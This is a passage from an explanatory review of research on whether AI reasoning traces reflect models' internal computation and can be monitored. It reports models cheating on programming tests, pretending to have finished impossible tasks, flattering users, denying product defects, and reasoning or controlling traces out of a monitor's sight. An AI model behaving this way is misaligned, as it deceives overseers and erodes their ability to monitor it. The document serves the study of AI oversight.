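hₜ is the hidden state of token t at one layer, and the weights a₁ to aₜ sum to 1. The probe turns the pooled state into a probability for each option. The researchers trained the probe on MMLU traces cut off at random points.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers accurately predicted the model's final choice from the start of the trace, long before the text reader could. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured this contrast by comparing how steeply each method's accuracy rose. If the reader's accuracy rose by 0.7 over a whole trace and the probe's by 0.2, the difference would be 0.5.

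| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A figure near zero means that extra text helped both methods equally. A probe that stayed 40 points ahead of the reader throughout would also score zero, even though the text revealed less than the hidden states. On GPQA, however, the methods started at about the same level, so the low figure for DeepSeek-R1 suggests that the text and hidden states became informative at a similar rate. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS.

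The size of the MMLU gap also depends on Gemini's instructions as the reader. It had to report what the text indicated and could reply "N/A", which discouraged it from solving the question itself. The gap therefore shows that the text didn't yet contain the answer, though a reader who tried to solve the question might still have guessed it.

In one MMLU trace, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned option B a probability above 90% from the first step. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, while the probability stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. They attribute it to training, which mainly rewards right answers and does little to make a model write briefly or state its answer early.

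Whether a question is easy depends on the model. On the same MMLU questions, the probe could read the answers of smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces only much later. For models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, its accuracy stayed flat until late in the trace. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a similar result for two small Qwen models on grade-school maths. After the first step, they could give the right answer to fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually solved.

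### Backtracking and early stopping

Written hesitation would clearly be performative if the model's answer was already settled. To look for this, Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step in DeepSeek-R1's traces that contained backtracking, reconsideration or a sudden realisation. They then separated the 215 of 522 MMLU traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher throughout.

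In those traces, one in 50 reasoning steps was marked (0.020 per step), compared with one in 22 (0.045) in the other traces. For backtracking alone, the rates were 0.001 and 0.003. So written hesitation mostly goes with real uncertainty, which gives the backtracking label some of the internal support that Jeong and colleagues' probes for reasoning operations didn't provide. But the abstract's claim that these steps appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probed belief is too strong, because settled traces had nearly half as many per step and some of the other traces may only have dipped slightly below 90%.

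The link also holds only for whole questions. When the researchers looked for a jump in the probe within ten steps of a marked step, the results were mixed. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered twice as often after a jump as at other times on MMLU, but not on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the written hesitation tended to come before the jump. The pattern also changed with the size of the window.

Some cases are clear. In a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, the probe at first predicted the Python 2 answer, with confidence rising to 90%. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe switched answers.

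If the answer can be read early, a developer can stop the trace there. Boppana and colleagues report savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA, with similar accuracy. For DeepSeek-R1, stopping at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens, and stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA saved 50%. Each setting kept 97% of the original performance, so a model that scored 90% would drop to about 87%. The later text therefore has some use. In the Python question, stopping at 90% confidence would have made Python 2 the final answer.

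### Matching single steps

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li and colleagues compared the trace with the model's internal states one step at a time, using the logit lens on nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. A model normally converts only its last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of what the model will predict.

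The researchers counted a model as committed at a step if the lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. They counted the text as having reached the answer at a step if the correct answer had appeared in the trace by then. Alignment is the share of steps on which these two labels match. Suppose a trace has ten steps, the lens probability rises above 0.3 at step 3 and stays there, and the answer first appears in the text at step 8. The labels differ on steps 3 to 7, so alignment is 50%.

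The average was 61.9%, but results varied widely between benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B reached 91.4% on a set of logic problems, while Qwen2.5-32B reached 4.4% on ProsQA, a set of planning problems. Li and colleagues sorted about 168,000 mismatches into five types.

| Type of mismatch | What happens | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | The text continues but the internal signal hardly changes | 58.0 |
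| Hidden reasoning | The signal shifts sharply with no matching change in the text | 19.9 |
| Contradictory state | The signal and the text strongly disagree | 15.5 |
| Silent correction | A run of disagreement ends without comment | 5.2 |
| Premature convergence | The signal settles at least two steps before the text | 1.4 |

The types overlap, and in one large sample 68.4% of the mismatched steps fitted more than one. "Confabulated" is a harsh word, since the researchers measured only that the signal stayed still, and they say they use it to describe timing.

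They tested whether the model needed those steps. Replacing the text of purely confabulated steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the trace at a confabulated step left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. The cutting result is weaker evidence, because if confabulated steps tend to come late, cutting there leaves more of the useful reasoning in place.

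Training changed the kind of mismatch more than the amount. Confabulated steps made up 57.6% of mismatches in Qwen2.5-32B and 37.4% in a version with the same architecture trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, while contradictory states rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. Someone who built a monitor to catch idle text would need a different one for the retrained model.

Surprisingly, the study found that traces tended to improve accuracy most where alignment was lowest. Across 35 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between alignment and the accuracy gained from writing a trace was −0.42. This correlation depends heavily on the ProsQA benchmark, and the rank correlation was weaker (−0.25) and not statistically significant.

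It also seems to conflict with *Reasoning Theater*, where the text matched the model's internal progress on questions that required reasoning. If a model has already settled on the right answer, it is hard to see why writing more would help. The low threshold may explain this, because a model that gives two options 0.5 each counts as committed even though it hasn't decided between them. But a threshold of 0.5 would exclude such ties, and Li and colleagues found similar alignment scores for thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, so ties probably don't explain much.

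The alignment scores also vary oddly between models. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 scored 89.5% with 7 billion parameters, 19.3% with 14 billion and 89.7% with 32 billion. All nine models scored either about 90% or below 26%. A real difference in reasoning is unlikely to produce that pattern, so the score may depend on how a model phrases its answer. A trace also counts as having reached the answer if it mentions the right option only to consider it. The study is still good evidence that much of the text after a certain point adds little, which Datta and colleagues also found by forcing early answers. But 61.9% shouldn't be taken as a general rate of faithfulness.

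### Reading hidden states as words

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tried to detect unfaithful traces by translating hidden states into words. Their October 2026 method, VERITAS, uses a relative of the logit lens called the Jacobian lens:

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is a hidden state from an intermediate layer, and W is the model's usual conversion from its last layer to words. The matrix J estimates how a small change in h would affect the last layer, at this token and later ones. The lens therefore gives the words that h makes the model more likely to write, now or later.

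The researchers took pairs of traces for the same question, one labelled faithful and the other unfaithful. They divided each trace into fifths and averaged the difference in hidden states for each layer and fifth. They then found the words that best matched each difference. On one dataset, the words most typical of faithful traces included "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess". To judge a new trace, the method measures how strongly its hidden states match these words, where in the trace and in which layers they match, and how the match changes. A simple classifier combines these measurements.

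The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful traces, over five datasets. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge reading the text | 0.575 | 0.502 |
| Probe on the last token of the trace | 0.637 | 0.644 |
| VERITAS | 0.749 | 0.737 |

The value of these scores depends on the labels. The BonaFide dataset contains 1,016 traces in which a model followed a planted misleading hint. A trace counts as faithful if it acknowledges relying on the hint, and 87.5% of the traces don't. This is the standard hint test, and it has the same weakness, since a trace that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete but otherwise accurate.

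The other four datasets come from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper acknowledges that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning path directly, so two experts instead read each trace for signs of unfaithfulness. The most common sign was a skipped step. The experts agreed closely (kappa of 0.81 to 0.97), but the researchers measured this after the two had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. The labels may also partly reflect how good the reasoning looks. The experts marked 52% of the traces with wrong answers as unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers.

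So all the labels come from the text, like Jeong and colleagues' labels. The LLM judges in the comparison were small models from 2024, so beating them doesn't show that the text lacks the information.

A more basic problem is that the hidden states mostly come from models that didn't write the text being tested. Other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote most of the traces, and Wang and colleagues fed the finished text through Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. In those cases, the hidden states can't contain whatever the original model computed but left out of the trace. VERITAS may be a useful classifier of text, but these experiments don't show that it detects a mismatch between a model's words and its own computation.

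Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) return to attribution graphs for the same task in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. Building graphs for every token in a long trace would take too much computation, so they use only a few informative tokens from each sentence. They then measure how far the sequence of graphs differs from a representation of the written sentences. The method beat earlier detectors, but it was tested on the same *FaithCoT-Bench* labels, so its scores also measure agreement with expert readers.

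### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A model may not use the information a probe reads, or may use it for something other than choosing its answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a model's hidden state has to carry an option's name just before the model writes it, whether or not the model will choose that option.

One experiment used synthetic puzzles to test probes on Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states at the token before the model first named a wrong option. A probe trained to predict the next name was right 96.6% of the time. A probe trained to predict the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance. The final answer became easy to predict from the hidden states only when the model was about to write it.

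The researchers then replaced the hidden state before one option's name with the hidden state from before another option's name. The model wrote the other name next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without a swap. The model used the information to write the next word, but apparently not to choose its answer.

On MMLU, however, the result was reversed. Han and colleagues used the type of probe from *Reasoning Theater* on Qwen3-8B, at points where the next option to appear in the trace wasn't the final answer. The probe for the final answer beat a simple baseline by 63 percentage points, compared with 23 for the probe for the next option. The final answer could be detected even before the trace had mentioned any option. On questions that the model got wrong, the probe picked the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the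 time, so it was detecting the model's choice rather than its knowledge of the right answer. These results largely answer the objection that MMLU probes only pick up the next word. The researchers couldn't establish why the puzzles differed, so each new task still needs a check of whether the probe is detecting the final answer or just the next option.

Researchers have to change an early answer to find out whether the model uses it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, with five small instruction-tuned models and four kinds of yes-or-no question. They recorded the hidden state at the last token before the trace. They took the difference between the average state before a "yes" and the average state before a "no" as a direction, much as Jeong and colleagues did for reasoning operations. This direction predicted the final answer with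 an AUROC above 0.9 in 14 of 20 combinations of model and task. It did worst on logical deduction, at 0.69 to 0.88, which was also the task where writing a trace generally helped most. This fits the finding in *Reasoning Theater* that an answer is readable early when the model hardly needs the trace.

The researchers then added a multiple of this direction to the hidden state at every token the model wrote. For every model and task, this changed more answers than adding a random direction of the same size. Some of the new traces contained invented facts. One model, pushed towards "yes" on a question about sports, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other traces contained true statements but ended with a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

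These results show that the direction affects the answer, but not how. The push also applied to the answer's tokens, so it may have changed the answer directly, which could explain the conclusions that didn't follow from the reasoning. The invented facts show that the push changed the reasoning too, and the model may then have followed that reasoning to the new answer. Cox and colleagues suggest stopping the push before the answer begins, which would separate these two effects.

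Li and colleagues' own check has a similar problem. They removed the direction for the correct answer's token from the hidden states, and this changed whether the model was right in up to 55% of cases, a figure from 20 questions and the strongest of several settings. Removing a token's direction also makes that token harder to write, so the result could change even if the model hadn't settled on the answer early.

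There is less evidence for models trained to reason at length. Cox and colleagues could partly predict the answers of one such model but could rarely change them. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with a different kind of choice, whether to call a software tool. A probe could predict the choice before the reasoning began, and pushing the model's internal states along the probe's direction reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. After a reversal, the trace often contained reasons for the new choice rather than against it.

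Boppana and colleagues used probes to read hidden states but didn't change those states. Their best evidence that DeepSeek-R1 can use an early answer is that, when forced to stop reasoning early, it usually gives the same answer it would have given at the end. This leaves some doubt, because the model runs a few more passes before it replies and could work out the answer then.

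## Frontier models in 2026: how much reasoning still appears in the trace

METR's hint tests and Boppana and colleagues' probes both suggest that a trace is better evidence of how a model reasons when the model can't do the task without writing. The likely reason is the depth limit that Korbak and colleagues describe. If a model can carry out ten dependent operations in a single pass and a problem needs forty, it has to write down intermediate results at least three times before it answers, so the trace contains some of its reasoning. A later model that can carry out all forty in one pass doesn't need to write anything before it answers, so any trace it does write may reveal less.

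### Ability without a trace

To measure how well a model reasons without a trace, researchers make it answer immediately and compare its results with the time people need for the same questions. Gould, Ward and colleagues did this with more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks, including mathematics, coding, puzzles and strategic reasoning. They report a 50% time horizon, the typical time a person takes on tasks that the model gets right half the time. If a model correctly answers half of the questions that typically take a person four minutes, its horizon is four minutes.

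This horizon has doubled roughly every year, according to a summary of *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by Ward, Gould and Woodruff. METR found that when models are free to write, the length of tasks they can complete doubles every few months. The hardest tasks a model can do therefore still depend on writing, perhaps more than before. That is only partly reassuring, because oversight depends on how much a model can work out unseen. A four-minute horizon that doubles every year becomes 32 minutes after three years, long enough for a person to make a simple plan.

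The time a person needs is a rough measure of reasoning, though. Someone might take ten minutes to look up a fact that a model has memorised, so a long horizon on some questions may reflect the model's knowledge more than its unwritten reasoning.

### OpenAI's tests

These horizons show only what a model could leave out of its trace. *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025 by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, presents a set of tests for what models do leave out. It defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor, usually another language model, can predict a specified property of a model's behaviour. An accurate trace in French would have low monitorability for a monitor that couldn't read French.

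Monitorability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The trace is incomplete, but a monitor that knows this fact can still follow it. The paper describes complete faithfulness as too strict a requirement for a safety measure, and as hard or impossible to measure.

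The 13 evaluations are of three types. One type, the intervention test, is a more natural version of the planted hint. In one such test, the model diagnoses a patient, and the researchers add the patient's own guess to the case notes. The monitor then judges whether the guess influenced the diagnosis.

Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few known ways. One problem asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, that travels 1,000 metres in an average lifetime of two microseconds. Experts listed three ways to solve it, each based on a different result from relativity. If the model gets the right answer, it almost certainly used one of them, so the monitor checks whether the trace contains any of the three.

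In outcome-property tests, the monitor predicts something that the researchers can establish from the model's actions or output. For example, the researchers set programming tasks that nobody can complete honestly, so if a program passes its tests, the model must have cheated. In one trace, the model considered tampering with its program's timing and called this "arguably cheating".

### Scoring the monitor

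The main score is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. Suppose a model cheats on 100 tasks and works honestly on another 100. If the monitor flags 80 of the first group and clears 95 of the second, the score is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores zero.

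Guan and colleagues rejected the more common F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, because it changes with how often a model misbehaves. For example, suppose a monitor correctly classifies 99% of cheating cases and 99% of honest ones. If half of 1,000 cases involve cheating, its F1 is 0.99. If only ten do, it wrongly flags about ten honest cases along with the ten cheating ones, and its F1 falls to 0.66. The g-mean² is 0.98 both times, so it allows a fairer comparison between a model that cheats often and one that rarely does.

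Intervention tests need an adjustment because some answers would have matched the hint anyway. In an example from the paper, a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint therefore accounts for at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, or 71% of the matching answers. A monitor that flags at least 71% of those answers gets a sensitivity score of 1, and one that flags 60% gets 0.60 / 0.71, or 0.85.

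This is generous to the monitor. In the same example, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so the hint accounts for 80 of the 85 points. A monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers and still get a full score. The researchers accept this because they can't tell which matching answers were accidental. Their process tests are also lenient, because they set the TNR to 1. They have no sound negative cases, since a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model failed to use a valid method.

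### Longer traces reveal more

Guan and colleagues found that most leading models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. They used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor for most of their experiments. A monitor that saw only the trace did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answer. When the researchers raised a model's reasoning effort, its traces grew longer and its monitorability score tended to rise.

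Guan and colleagues' result need not contradict Chen and colleagues' finding that traces which left out a hint tended to be longer. Chen and colleagues compared traces written at the same setting, where length may partly reflect how hard a question was or how much the model had to argue for the hinted answer, while Guan and colleagues changed the setting itself. Guan and colleagues' result is also compatible with the finding that much of a long trace is dispensable, because a monitor may need only one revealing sentence.

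Some tests may have had poor results because the misbehavior took little reasoning. In one group of tasks, a tool or some vital information was missing, which made the tasks impossible, and the model could misbehave just by pretending it had finished. Guan and colleagues found cases in which the trace gave no sign of the lie, and they suggest that so simple a lie probably needs no written reasoning. Agreeing with someone also takes little reasoning, and OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports very low scores on a test of whether models side with the user in a personal dispute.

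Model size also seems to affect how much the trace reveals. The researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100. A smaller model at higher reasoning effort could often match the ability of a larger one at low effort and produce a more revealing trace, but it cost more to run. They call this extra cost a monitorability tax. Its size is uncertain because they trained each model only once and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

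Asking the model afterwards about its behaviour, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way, also helped the monitor. It helped more when the monitor could read the new trace the model wrote before replying, rather than the reply alone. This fits Hao and colleagues' finding that models often give false explanations of their answers when asked.

Over two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little. One test seemed to show a decline late in training, but in April 2026 Guan and colleagues traced it to noise. They had sampled 30 answers with the intervention and 30 without, and kept every question on which the difference was above zero. With samples of that size and a base rate of 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 13 percentage points. If an intervention has no effect, the difference will still be above zero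 about half the time by chance, and the monitor will have no influence to detect.

The corrected method uses 60% of the answers to decide whether a question shows a real effect and the remaining 40% to compute the score. Late in training, too few questions passed for the researchers to report a score. The apparent decline had occurred because the model stopped showing the behaviour that the monitor was supposed to detect. Such tests generally become harder to run as a model's behaviour improves, because there are fewer cases that can show whether its traces would expose bad behaviour.

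### Pretraining, architecture and training data

By late 2026, OpenAI was more pessimistic. Its November paper, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, examines how each stage of development affects how well a model reasons without a trace and how well it can deliberately change what its trace shows, which is called controllability.

Improvements in pretraining increase the first. Developers track these improvements with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

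perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity before further training reason better without a trace, and that some changes in architecture also help. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability.

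OpenAI describes both quantities as imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and a model that can control its trace may never do so unless prompted. The findings on reinforcement learning therefore don't contradict those of 2025. The earlier study measured what monitors could detect in practice, while the later one measured abilities that could make detection harder. OpenAI nonetheless concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable.

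The perplexity result is the most troubling because a developer can't easily avoid it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that progress in predicting text is key to understanding AI progress overall. If so, the better prediction that makes a model more useful also makes it less dependent on writing. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a LessWrong post, collects evidence for the same link and asks all the leading companies to publish how perplexity relates to their models' time horizons when they work without a trace. The link is a correlation, and lower perplexity presumably also improves reasoning with a trace. The evidence shows that models can do more reasoning without writing it down, but not that they leave a larger share of their work on hard tasks unwritten.

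Architecture could also affect how much reasoning appears in the trace. draganover notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. Such a model sends its results back through the same layers before writing each token, so information from a late layer can reach an early one without going through the text. That weakens the depth argument for expecting long reasoning to appear in the trace. Looping raises the limit on silent reasoning but doesn't remove it, because the number of loops still restricts how much the model can do per token.

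OpenAI's system card for Astra, the safety report published with the model, records a drop in monitorability compared with earlier models. When Astra misbehaved in the tests, its traces contained less evidence of it. This is a more direct measurement than either proxy, but it doesn't establish the cause of the drop, which could be looping, better pretraining or some other change in training.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, has reached a similar conclusion. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling their traces when asked. In May, the institute had predicted that oversight would get harder. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in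 AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that support monitoring were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The institute also thinks that no other method can yet fully replace reading the trace.

This agreement is somewhat more credible because the institute doesn't build the models it tests. Current traces still have some use, because models still have to write to complete most of the long tasks that developers now give to agents. The loss is greatest for short decisions, such as whether to flatter a user or lie about a broken tool, where traces were already weak evidence in the 2025 tests.

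### When training grades the trace

A trace can also become less informative because training rewards it for looking good. Suppose a model guesses the same answer four times. In two traces it writes that it is guessing, and in the other two it presents the guess as a calculation. A grader that scores only the answers gives all four the same score, so training favours neither kind of trace. A grader that also scores the traces might give 8 out of 10 to those that present a calculation and 6 to those that disclose the guess. Under the group formula that DeepSeek used, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is 1, so the first kind gets an advantage of +1 and the second −1. Training then makes the model less likely to write that it is guessing, although it guessed every time.

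If training grades the trace, a model may learn to write what satisfies the grader instead of recording its reasoning. OpenAI researchers found that models under strong pressure of this kind can keep misbehaving while their traces reveal less of it. The company therefore tries not to put strong pressure on traces during training.

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the language models that graded answers during reinforcement learning had accidentally been able to see the traces. These graders scored about 1.5% of the attempts by GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the affected models. OpenAI discovered the problem when it built a system to detect this kind of error and ran it on past training. Anthropic had made the same mistake, exposing traces in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

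OpenAI gave several reasons for thinking the harm was small. Seeing the trace had no easily measurable effect on the graders' scores. The models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training, and when the company repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, the score again showed no effect. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on traces. The pressure didn't change the features of the traces that the researchers examined, even though all but one of these experiments had more affected samples than any of the released models.

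Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly accepts OpenAI's analysis. The reviewer, who saw a draft of OpenAI's report, estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise cause. The remaining concern is about effects too small or too specific for the tests to detect.

Redwood illustrates this with a hypothetical model that mentions a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and loses reward only in those. With 1.5% of attempts affected, that would be 15 in every million attempts. (Redwood's figure is ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without otherwise changing its traces, and neither the graders' average scores nor the monitorability score would change noticeably. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training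 suppressed something of this kind.

Even a tiny fraction of a training run can contain many tokens. Redwood guesses that one run might involve ten trillion. OpenAI's comparison of graders can't rule out that seeing the trace changed 1% of the scores, and 1% of 1.5% of ten trillion is 1.5 billion tokens. Most published research on how quickly such pressure damages traces has used less training than that. OpenAI's own experiments partly address this concern, but they didn't test whether a model stops mentioning rare and alarming things, which might happen at a different rate.

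Even in Redwood's scenario, the trace would probably still show the model planning a harmful act when it tried to carry one out, but researchers would lose an early sign that it had the goal. Redwood also suspects that other causes matter more than this accident. A model trained on an earlier model's output can inherit its uninformative traces, which fits OpenAI's later finding that model-generated data can increase controllability. Rewards for good-looking answers can also change how traces look.

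### Rewarding informative traces

If training can make traces less informative by accident, it might also make them more informative on purpose. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward that needs no grader. The model writes several traces and outputs for the same prompt, and each trace earns a reward for how much it helps to predict its own output:

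r = (1/length of o) × [log p(o | x, z) − log(average of p(o | x, z′))]

Here x is the prompt, z is the trace, o is the output that followed it, and the average is over all the traces z′ sampled for that prompt. The reward is an estimate of mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable tells you about another.

Suppose a model writes four traces for the missing-file question, and one of them leads to the one-token answer C. The probability of C is 0.9 after that trace, and 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 after the others. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. If the probability were 0.9 after all four traces, the reward would be zero, because knowing which trace the model wrote wouldn't help predict the answer.

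A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code that links traces to outputs. To discourage that, Anwar and colleagues penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace. They also cap the reward for traces that are already informative, so training concentrates on the others.

They tested the method on models whose traces had become less informative in different ways. One was GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to write shorter traces. An LLM judge scored its traces from 0 to 4 for completeness and readability. On GPQA science questions, the shortening had lowered the average score from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. Like other labels based only on text, these scores don't show that the model relied on the added steps.

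The programming experiment provides better evidence. The researchers started with a small Qwen model that often passed the visible tests without solving the problem. Its traces rarely showed that it was doing this.

| Model | Cheats (%) | Solves the problem (%) | Cheating that the monitor catches (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Information reward only | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |
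| Reward plus penalty | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |

Anwar and colleagues prefer the version with the penalty because it solves more problems and causes few false alarms. The version without the penalty does better on OpenAI's score, g-mean², with about 0.44 compared with 0.36. A company that monitors millions of honest conversations might reasonably care more about the false alarms.

Most of the improvement came from the model cheating less, which the researchers found depended mainly on its new traces. When they held the trace fixed, it made little difference whether the old or the new version of the model wrote the program, so the text was affecting the output. The remaining cheating was also easier to detect. A customer-service model that denied product defects changed in much the same way. Its denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant cases, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the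 remaining denials, up from 39.5% before the change.

The method also helped with a model whose traces nobody had deliberately damaged. Monitors read part of a trace and predicted whether the model's reply would be unsafe. After training, the monitors' balanced accuracy rose by 3 to 11 percentage points across three benchmarks. A probe on the model's hidden states improved by 3 to 9 points.

Evidence that the steps became more important to the answer is weaker. Anwar and colleagues used the rollout method from *Legibility is Not Interpretability* to measure the share of traces with at least one consequential stretch of reasoning. On personal disputes with a cue that favoured one answer, this share rose from 24% to 32%, but the 95% intervals overlap considerably (16% to 33% and 23% to 41%). The traces also more than doubled in length, and consequential stretches became less frequent within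 them.

Under the reward's formula, a post-hoc rationalisation that names the chosen option can score as well as an accurate record, because it can predict the output just as well. An accurate trace also earns nothing if all the other traces lead to the same answer. Anwar and colleagues aim for traces that help a monitor predict behaviour, and don't claim that the method makes traces a complete account of the computation.

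The method still puts pressure on the trace, even without a grader. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate what it writes. They checked for this on the GPQA questions and found no meaningful increase in controllability after adjusting for length. Most of their experiments began with models that they or other researchers had deliberately made less transparent. Nobody yet knows whether the method would work on a model like Astra, whose traces became less revealing without anyone intending it, or whether the gains would last through further training.
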